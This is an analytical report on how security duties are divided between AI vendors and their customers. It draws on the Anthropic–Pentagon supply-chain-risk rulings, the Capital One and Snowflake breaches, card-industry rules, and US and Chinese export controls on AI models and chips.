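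The last complaint concerned an actual military operation. Michael said an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation when speaking to a software contractor. He did not identify any attempt to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to it. The D.C. Circuit, apparently referring to the same episode, concluded that the department was left uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed.

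### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth used two statutes, and challenges under the newer one go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, passed in 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
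| What the law allows | Excluding the supplier from national security systems | Barring the agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Anthropic's free-speech claim | Succeeded | Failed |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The wording explains part of the difference. It is hard to call an American company with a Top Secret facility clearance an "adversary" for rejecting a contract term. "Any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product is a much broader category, and the D.C. Circuit's majority evidently thought it could include a vendor that openly builds restrictions into its own model. Anthropic argued in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that Congress also meant this statute to stop intentional sabotage by hostile actors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the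 majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records describe different threats.

The courts also emphasised different facts about Anthropic's control over Claude, both of them accurate. Judge Rita Lin in California focused on Anthropic's inability to do anything to Claude after delivery. She reasoned that, without remote access, Anthropic differed from other vendors only in the government's claim that it could not "trust" the company, and she found that this claim rested mainly on Anthropic's public criticism. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, emphasised that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" before delivery.

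Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the designation was a spectacular overreach and saw no evidence of malice. She later dissented on whether Anthropic fits the statute's definition, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

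Henderson's concern about malice matters because the majority's reasoning is so general. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse, and it said in its announcement that it would not give the Pentagon models without safety training. If trained refusals and an unpredictable model are enough to justify exclusion, the Secretary could choose to exclude almost any vendor. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic complains of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

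Thayer (2026) argues for the majority's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court. Thayer accepts that a vendor may criticise the government and decline its business, and that judges should review national security claims. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical software reserves control over lawful military uses. This uncertainty is a strong reason to buy from another supplier but a weaker reason to use a law about sabotage. Neither Anthropic nor Lin disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

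Neither ruling cancels the other, since each concerns its own statute and the D.C. Circuit does not hear appeals from California. The Pentagon reaffirmed the 4713 designation on 3 June, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026), and the designation remained in force after the September ruling. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

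### Why the vendor with less control lost

There are at least three explanations, and they fit different parts of the story.

The simplest explanation is the wording of the contract. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic did not. In April, the D.C. Circuit identified Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the supply-chain risk designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that other vendors would never hold a "veto power" over the department. The disagreement over wording accounts well for who got the contract, but not for the punishment. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years, and in that time it gave the company its security clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

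The California court preferred a political explanation, that the government wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised it in public. The timing supports this. The court found no mention of a supply chain risk before the dispute became public, and Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties the day after Amodei published a statement about the dispute. Both men attacked the company's ideology. Days earlier, Hegseth had also threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with believing it might sabotage the military.

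Another explanation, which the government itself gave, is trust. A customer has to rely partly on the good faith of a model's maker, and a hostile maker is a danger. According to Parloff (2026), part of the government's case at the July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* was that the model might contain undisclosed guardrails. But the Pentagon's conduct counts against this explanation. On 4 March, two days after signing his memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Other agencies later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

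The contract and trust explanations also conflict. If the missing clause was the problem, agreeing to it should have been enough. But the government told the California court that it would have feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have protected Anthropic. In Washington, the majority rejected the free-speech claim because it believed the department had acted in response to Anthropic's refusal of an essential term.

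OpenAI probably got the work because of the contract wording, and the government probably treated Anthropic as severely as it did because of their public quarrel. Technical control seems to have mattered little. If the Pentagon had mainly feared that a vendor would interfere during a war, it probably would not have accepted a system whose filters OpenAI can change at will. It may have found those filters easier to accept because OpenAI presented its limits as largely matching existing law, whereas Anthropic openly reserved two limits of its own. These conclusions are tentative because they rest on a comparison of only two vendors, one of which was in a public fight with the president.

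### How much applies to a bank

A bank cannot designate anyone a supply chain risk, and would normally respond to unacceptable terms by buying another model. But the designations can still affect it. If the bank does work for the Pentagon, the 4713 designation could prevent it from using Claude for that work, though its refund agent for ordinary account holders should be unaffected. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. That would be expensive, but the ruling's limits are unclear. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens the range of conduct that counts as a risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

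Well before any court ruled, more than a hundred enterprise customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the consequences of doing business with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. So when a bank plans for the withdrawal of a vendor's model, it should consider disputes between the vendor and its own government as well as sanctions.

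The technical facts of the Pentagon case apply poorly to customers that use Anthropic's API. Anthropic had no kill switch at the Pentagon because other organisations ran the model. When a bank uses the API, Anthropic runs the model, so the interference that the government could not show in its own case would be technically easy.

The complaint about uncertainty applies most widely to other customers. Any customer with important work, like the health agency or the bank's fraud team, needs to know in advance which requests a model will refuse. The bank could ask for a written list of prohibited uses, a chance to test each new version on its own tasks before the vendor retires the old one, and a named contact who must answer requests for exceptions within a fixed time.

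A bank probably should not try hard to get an "all lawful purposes" clause. Most banks lack the Pentagon's bargaining power, and the clause would not stop a filter from blocking a lawful question about money laundering. The Pentagon wanted to keep its future uses open, but a bank can usually describe what it intends to do with a model. A vendor that has agreed to a specific list of uses can test its filters against that list before the contract starts.

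## How enterprise security has divided the same duties

Banks shared security work with their suppliers long before they bought AI models. They rent machines and databases from cloud companies, and they have spent decades working out with shops and card networks who has to protect card numbers. Some of these arrangements failed badly enough that regulators and courts examined why, and card networks have measured what happened after they changed their rules.

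### Capital One and its cloud firewall

In 2019, an intruder copied the American bank Capital One's records on more than 106 million people, which were stored on machines rented from AWS. Under the usual division of duties, AWS secured the data centres and the software that ran them. The bank configured its own firewall and decided which of its programs could open which files. The intruder, Paige Thompson, was a former AWS employee but, according to International Business Times, got in through the bank's firewall.

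The bank had misconfigured this firewall. Thompson sent it a request that made it get the firewall's credentials from an internal AWS service and return them to her, so the firewall acted as a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. The credentials gave access to far more of the bank's storage than a firewall needs.

In August 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, fined Capital One $80 million over a data breach, or about 75 cents for each person affected. Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) describes this as the regulator's first significant penalty against a bank for a breach. The OCC (2020) said that the bank had failed to set up effective risk assessment before moving much of its IT to the public cloud, and to correct the deficiencies in time. Willkie's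 *OCC fines Capital One $80 million for cloud security violations* (2020) dates the move to about 2015, four years before the breach. The findings also covered the design of network security controls, according to Fox Rothschild (2020). CIO Dive reports that the Federal Reserve gave Capital One's board 90 days to submit a plan for better risk management.

AWS paid no part of the fine, but the OCC supervises banks, so this does not clear AWS of blame. In October 2019, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, arguing that its main competitors had already protected their equivalent services against this trick. AWS maintained that its systems had worked as designed. In November 2019, it released a version of the credential service that resists the trick, but left customers to decide whether to require it.

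The closest equivalent in AI is a permission check. A bank decides which records its agent can open, so a regulator can reasonably hold the bank responsible if the agent can open all of them. The comparison is weaker for refusal logic because a customer cannot inspect it the way an auditor could have read Capital One's firewall settings and found the mistake. The customer cannot read a vendor's classifier or list everything a model will refuse. A regulator could still expect the bank to establish, before deploying the agent, which controls the vendor runs and which the bank must supply. AI shared-responsibility tables can help, but the bank has to check them against the product it is buying.

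### Snowflake's optional second factor

Snowflake sells online data storage and analysis. In early 2024 it ran the login system, but each customer decided whether its staff had to use *multi-factor authentication* (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Customers could also restrict logins to trusted network addresses.

In 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to log in to the accounts of about 165 Snowflake customers. The security firm Mandiant found no breach of Snowflake's own systems, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Malware on other computers had collected the passwords, some as early as November 2020. The affected accounts had no multi-factor authentication or network restrictions, and the stolen passwords still worked. Mandiant told TechTarget that in many cases customers had not changed them for up to four years.

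Snowflake had 9,822 customers at the time, so the thieves reached about 1.7% of them. That share depended on which customers' passwords the thieves had, so it is a poor measure of how many other customers had left MFA off.

Snowflake learned of the thefts on 23 May 2024. It turned MFA on by default for accounts created from October, then announced that it would block password-only logins for everyone by November 2025. It later postponed the final deadline by almost a year. The revised dates below come from Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*.

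| Requirement | Original date | Revised date |
|---|---|---|
| People need MFA when they use a password in Snowflake's web interface | August 2025 | September 2025 to January 2026 |
| People need MFA when they use a password in any other tool | August 2025 | May to July 2026 for new users, August to October 2026 for all |
| Programs can no longer log in with a password | November 2025 | May to July 2026 for new programs, August to October 2026 for all |

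Krebs (2026), in *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions*, wrote in late September that Snowflake had since mandated MFA on all accounts. But the official timetable did not end for another month, and it exempts trial accounts and the "reader" accounts that outsiders use to view shared data.

Snowflake's plan moved from a default to a requirement. In the original version, an early stage would have exempted customers with their own login policies, while later stages would have applied to them too. A default protects customers that never looked at the setting, but a requirement causes more trouble because it also binds those that deliberately chose the weaker option. In October 2025, Snowflake simplified the milestones and added two months because customers had found the schedule too complex.

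Programs were particularly difficult because a program that copies data overnight cannot read a code from a phone. Snowflake's alternatives include *workload identity federation*, in which the platform that runs a program confirms the program's identity, so there is no stored password to steal.

Other vendors have published figures on the effects of such changes. In 2021, Google automatically enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step verification, and it later reported that compromised accounts among them fell by half. Microsoft has turned on "security defaults", including MFA, for new business customers since October 2019. It reported in 2022 that organisations with these defaults had 80% less account compromise than its customers overall. Google's figure is more persuasive because it compares the same people over time, whereas the organisations in Microsoft's comparison may differ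 in other ways, such as size. Both companies were measuring their own products, but effects this large are unlikely to come entirely from favourable counting.

Snowflake is therefore a strong precedent for moving responsibility for a control from customer to vendor. The control already existed and worked, but customers had left it off even though they had strong reasons to protect their own data. The vendor could require it of everyone while knowing almost nothing about their businesses.

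Some AI controls meet the same conditions. A vendor can require MFA for every administrator who can change an agent's settings. It could also make every access key expire after a few weeks, or replace keys with identity federation, because anyone who copies a key can use it, like a password without a second factor. Anthropic already enforces rules on access keys for customers with relaxed cybersecurity filters. The risk of a thief stealing a key from one of the bank's engineers would be a good reason to extend such rules to all customers.

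### Who pays for the missing setting

Customers and their clients have been arguing in court about who should have turned MFA on. The federal lawsuits over the thefts are before one judge in Montana. The US District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation* summarises their common allegation, which is that Snowflake operates under a "shared responsibility" model and is therefore jointly responsible with its customers for protecting the data. Cloud companies usually cite shared responsibility to explain which duties are not theirs.

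The car-parts retailer Advance Auto Parts and the department-store company Neiman Marcus, both Snowflake customers, have already paid $10 million and $3.5 million respectively to settle data breach suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025). In December 2025, the court dismissed the Neiman Marcus plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake after a joint request.

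Snowflake has had less success with other plaintiffs. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that the judge found consumers had standing, or a sufficient stake in the case to sue. Parents and students from Los Angeles may also pursue negligence claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025). These rulings let the claims go ahead without deciding whether Snowflake was at fault. Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL* reports that an appeals court in the same litigation refused to send claims against the lender LendingTree to private arbitration.

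The customer and the vendor can therefore both end up in court over an optional setting, where the customer has to explain why it left the setting off and the vendor has to explain why it allowed that.

### Checking a password and judging misuse

The Snowflake thefts harmed not only the companies whose passwords were stolen but also those companies' customers. The Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* puts the victim companies' losses at over $9.5 million, excluding losses to their own customers, at least 100 million people. The thieves took passport numbers, bank details and records of whom people had called.

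Still, the company that lost these people's data knew who they were and could warn them, and they knew whom to sue. If a thief uses the bank's AI model to attack another company, that company may never learn that the model was involved, and the bank might notice only a larger bill. The bank therefore has less reason to prevent this misuse than Snowflake's customers had to protect their own databases, and 165 of those customers had left MFA off anyway. On this point, the case for a vendor's requirement is stronger in AI than it was at Snowflake.

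The nature of the check favours the opposite conclusion, because the vendor can tell whether a code from a phone matches without knowing anything about the employee's work. If the system wrongly locks somebody out, the bank's help desk can confirm who they are and issue a new code. A fraud analyst whose question about recruiting students resembles a criminal's has no equivalent remedy, because no code could prove how the analyst will use the answer. If a vendor required every customer to use the same strict fraud filter, the filter would block this kind of legitimate work every day.

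MFA also verifies only who is logging in, so a dishonest employee with a valid password and phone still passes. Requiring it for AI accounts would keep out many thieves but would not prevent misuse by people the customer has authorised.

Although a login can be checked against a right answer, Snowflake needed more than two years after the thefts to finish phasing in its requirement, mostly because customers had to rebuild programs that depended on passwords. They had to do that work only once, but a misuse filter changes whenever attackers change their methods, and each update could break something that had been working. An AI vendor that wants to make a filter compulsory should probably let customers test new versions first, except during an attack.

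### Written duties and sealed terminals for payment cards

If a thief copies a payment card in a shop, the bank that issued the card may have to refund the cardholder. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard therefore require shops to follow the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS).

The standard requires companies to document how they divide duties between them. A shop that uses an outside payment service must record which requirements the service meets, which the shop meets and which they share, and the service must acknowledge its part in writing. The shop cannot assume, for example, that the service handles encryption.

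Anyone can write a similar table for AI, but the card networks can also enforce theirs. Their rules bind the banks that process card payments, and those banks write the rules into their contracts with shops. A shop that ignores the standard may face higher charges or lose the ability to take cards. No organisation sits between AI vendors and all their customers in this way. A cloud company that sells several vendors' models comes closest, since it has contracts with both sides, but a customer can avoid its rules by buying directly from a vendor or downloading an open-weight model.

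The payment terminal on a shop's counter is a vendor-side control on the customer's premises. Under the industry's rules for devices that accept PINs, a terminal must detect attempts to open it and immediately erase its secret keys. Without the keys, it can no longer encrypt a PIN in a form that the payment system accepts, so it is useless to a thief who opens it. The shop must also keep a list of its terminals and inspect them regularly, because the sensors inside may not detect a false card slot glued to the front.

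A licensed AI model on sealed hardware could work like a card terminal, with remote attestation to confirm which software is running. But a card terminal has only a few narrow tasks, and the issuing bank's computers approve or decline most payments. The terminal's keys also have limited value to a thief, because the payment system can stop accepting a compromised terminal and the shop can replace it. A vendor cannot disable copies of a model's weights once somebody has extracted them, so the seal on an AI system has to withstand a far better-funded attacker.

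### The chip-card liability shift

Until 2015, American shops had little reason to buy terminals that could read chip cards, because the issuing bank usually bore the loss from counterfeit cards. A criminal can copy the fixed data on an older card's magnetic stripe onto a blank card. A chip holds a secret key and uses it to produce a different code for each payment, so data copied from one payment can't be used for the next.

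In October 2015, the card networks shifted the loss from counterfeit fraud in shops, broadly, to the party that had not adopted chips. Guia (2018), in *Visa*, describes the change as a way to drive chip adoption.

| | Shop's terminal reads chips | Shop's terminal reads only stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine card has a chip | Issuing bank pays | Shop pays |
| Genuine card has no chip | Issuing bank pays | Issuing bank pays |

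A shop could keep its old terminal and accept the risk. Petrol stations got several more years because replacing the readers in their pumps was expensive.

Visa (2019) reports that US merchant locations accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to more than 3.7 million in June 2019, or about 80% of storefronts. By March 2019, counterfeit fraud at merchants that had completed the upgrade was 87% lower than in September 2015. It had already fallen by 76% in the two years to December 2017, according to Visa (2018).

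Part of that drop may have come from criminals taking their counterfeits to shops without chip readers. But counterfeit fraud fell by 62% across all US merchants, so most of the improvement was real. The liability rule's contribution is harder to determine, because banks were issuing chip cards at the same time and some shops would have upgraded anyway. The rule probably sped up a change that the United States had put off for longer than much of Europe.

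The rule worked partly because it was easy to apply. After each counterfeit payment, the network could look up whether the card had a chip and whether the terminal could read it, and the loss was an exact sum that one party could pay another. If an attacker gets help from a bank's AI model, the vendor's filter, the bank's settings and a stolen key may all have contributed, and no one can determine how much each mattered. Liability rules for AI need some other way to divide the blame, or a few tests as simple as the chip check, such as whether the customer had turned on MFA.

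Chips also did not protect payments on websites, where the buyer types in the card number. The Federal Reserve estimated that fraud on remote card payments rose from about $3.4 billion in 2015 to $4.6 billion in 2016, while fraud on in-person payments fell from $3.7 billion to $2.9 billion. Growth in online shopping may explain part of the rise, but criminals who could no longer use counterfeit cards in shops could also turn to online fraud. Similarly, people who meet a strict filter on a vendor's API can run an open-weight model with no filter.

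## What export controls say about where a model runs

Export controls restrict the goods, services and information that a company may send abroad (Cremean, 2026). After delivery, a government that licenses such a sale has to rely largely on the buyer's word about how the buyer uses the item, a problem AI vendors also face. US and Chinese officials have recently had to decide whether merely letting someone abroad use an AI model counts as exporting it.

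### Exports, end users and warning signs

If an American company sends a server full of AI chips to a buyer in Frankfurt, that is an *export*. If the buyer later ships it to Shanghai, that is a *re-export*, which may need a US licence even if no American is involved, because US rules still apply to the item after it leaves the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules, which also cover software and technical information. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a colleague at the next desk who is a Chinese national, US law treats this *release* as an export to China, known as a "deemed export".

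Whether a licence is needed can also depend on the *end user*, who will have the item, and the *end use*, what they will do with it. Selling a chip to a military laboratory may require a licence even if selling the same chip to a bank in the same city does not.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires sellers to follow up warning signs, or "red flags", but does not expect them to investigate every customer from scratch. One example of a red flag is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. BIS treats a seller who deliberately avoids finding out the truth as having known it. An AI vendor that looks for misuse on its API does similar work, but can keep looking after the sale.

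### Does remote use count as an export?

For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS held that its rules did not cover computing power supplied over a network. It reached this conclusion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), people abroad could use a program on a US server if they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

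A London bank that uses an American model through an API seems to meet these conditions, because it sends prompts and gets text back while the weights stay on the vendor's machines. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion from the definition of a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, since it does not reveal the technology.

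A separate exclusion for encrypted data, in section 734.18 of the regulations (BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*), is still in force. A company can send or store controlled software abroad without exporting it if the software stays encrypted from sender to recipient and no third party gets the key. The company must also not deliberately store it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. Learn Export Compliance's *Navigating the Export Implications of Cloud Computing* points out that the cloud customer has to meet these conditions, which makes sense because the customer controls the encryption.

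This exclusion would let a vendor keep an encrypted backup of its weights in many foreign data centres. It probably doesn't help a vendor that wants to run the model there, because the machine has to decrypt the weights to use them.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly covered chips but also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Open-weight models were exempt. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026. The withdrawal apparently leaves the US control list with no category for model weights.

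### The order to cut off foreign users

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department took a very different view of remote use. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Commerce has often used such letters for chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

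Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter followed a warning from a US company about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models. It could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The U.S. Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day.

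*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case for the order. Export controls have always covered intangible software and technology, and if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious response is to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. This reasonably explains what the government wanted, but it doesn't show that the law allowed the order. Commerce relied partly on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet it applied the order to Canadians and Britons too. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

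Harvard Law Review discusses a narrower theory, suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, that an individual answer might be controlled "technology" if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. Under this theory, a vendor's output filter could serve as an export control by blocking only those answers. The June letter applied to the models as a whole, so it did not use this theory.

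The order shows that a vendor can completely withdraw a model that runs on its own machines or those of its cloud partners. But the vendor often lacks the facts to withdraw access selectively, because only the customer knows its employees' nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that customers may have to control access by foreign staff themselves, including indirect access through internal tools and agents, which would mean running their own permission checks.

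On 26 June, before lifting the controls, Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. An exemption for whole organisations is much easier for a vendor to apply, because the vendor needs only a list of accounts.

### Rented chips and the identity of cloud customers

The other disputed form of remote access is renting the chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced American chips may be able to rent them in a Malaysian data centre and train its own model there. The company then has the weights, so American model vendors have no control over that model.

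On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the bill was still waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the idea but finds the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have the power it claimed in June.

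BIS acted without the bill, through a rule that took effect on 19 November. Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export or re-export advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule therefore regulates the shipment of chips according to who will use them remotely. It narrows the old cloud exemption but does not generally make answering a foreigner's prompt an export.

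Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Some buyers with American parent companies are exempt.

A data centre operator can follow such rules only if it knows who its customers are. In January 2024, Commerce proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used for malicious hacking. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty a year later. In June 2026, two congressmen introduced a bill to let cloud companies report suspicious customers voluntarily, which suggests that the companies had no general duty to report them at the time. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026)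 quotes one sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, as saying that the bill would give companies the "legal clarity" to report.

The Commerce Department already includes identification duties in some chip licences. A January 2026 rule allows case-by-case approval for selling certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* describes the conditions, which include giving BIS lists of intended remote users. The government can refuse a sale based on the list, but the list shows only whom the buyer expects to serve.

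### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or API. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

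The controls would ban the export of a few technologies. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), these include the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or core government work. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

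| Arrangement | US rules in late 2026 | China's draft | If the customer breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer abroad uses the vendor's API | Generally not an export, although the June order treated it as one | Not covered | The vendor can cut off access |
| Vendor's private model runs on the customer's machines abroad | Sending the weights is an export, but the control list apparently has no category for them | Covered if the model contains restricted technology | The vendor can sue and stop updates, but the copy may keep running |
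| Anyone can download the weights | Largely outside the rules | Exempt if already public, otherwise simpler licensing | Nobody can withdraw the model |

China's draft and the withdrawn US weights rule both do not restrict remote use, where the vendor keeps the most control, and both apply their strictest terms to private copies abroad. Both are lenient towards open-weight models, over which the vendor has the least control. This leniency would make little sense if governments only wanted to keep dangerous capabilities under control, but they also want foreign companies to adopt their country's models.

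The draft could also make it harder for a foreign bank to run a Chinese model on its own servers. The vendor might need an export licence to deliver a copy, but not to offer the same model through an API.

### What a buyer's promise is worth

When a controlled item goes abroad, the buyer typically promises in writing to use it only for the stated purpose and not to pass it on. BIS can check the buyer before the sale and inspect the goods afterwards, but it needs the host government's cooperation, which China has sometimes withheld. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to put a company on a list of unverified buyers if its government prevents a check for 60 days, and to start the process of adding it to a much stricter blacklist if the check is still blocked after another 60.

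The best evidence of how often such promises fail comes from AI chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025), Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They also found that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The range is too wide to establish a failure rate, but even the low estimate would imply more than a few dishonest buyers.

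Inspections can fail too. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They allege that the conspirators set up thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to find while the real ones were elsewhere. In a case the Justice Department announced in December 2025, smugglers replaced the labels on Nvidia chips with those of a fictitious company.

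A promise about model weights is harder to check than a promise about chips. An inspector with a list of serial numbers can notice that 500 chips are missing, but copying weights leaves the original in place. Even a very large model can fit on a portable drive, and a thief can rent the hardware needed to run it.

The buyer's promise, like the terms of a software licence, mainly deters buyers with something to lose. A blacklist would hurt a bank that wants to keep buying American technology, but not a shell company set up to place one order. The seller's checks on who owns the buyer and whether the order fits the buyer's business may therefore be more effective than any wording in the contract.

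### Chips that prove where they are

Location verification is meant to make the promise less important by letting the seller check where a chip is. One method times the exchange used in remote attestation. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and measures the time $t$ until the signed reply arrives.

No signal travels faster than light, so the distance $d$ between the server and the chip satisfies

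$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away. Mainland China is more than 1,500 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. A smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key or compromise the server.

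In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for advanced chips sold abroad. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional location software for its customers. Such software helps an honest company find stolen machines, but a smuggler will not install it.

A vendor could use the same method for a licensed model. If the bank's machines failed the location check, the vendor could refuse to renew the key that decrypts the weights, provided remote attestation showed that the lock was intact. This would not work at an air-gapped site.

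However, verifying a chip's location does not identify its users. A chip can be in Malaysia while a company in Shanghai rents it, so the November rule considers where the data centre's customers are headquartered. BIS introduced the same test for direct buyers in November 2023, and Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* reports that later guidance confirmed the test was still in effect. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence for advanced chips, as its parent does.

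### Ownership bans and distillation

Vendors have set similar limits in their own terms of service. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported countries in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China. Blocking by country stops only people who make little effort to get around it, since anyone can route traffic through a server elsewhere. The ownership rule also covers foreign subsidiaries, but the vendor has to find out who owns each customer, and a customer can lie about that when it opens an account.

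Even if a vendor never shares its weights, others can copy some of what they contain through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) had already rejected such accusations in July, saying that Washington was politicising technology and smearing Chinese companies.

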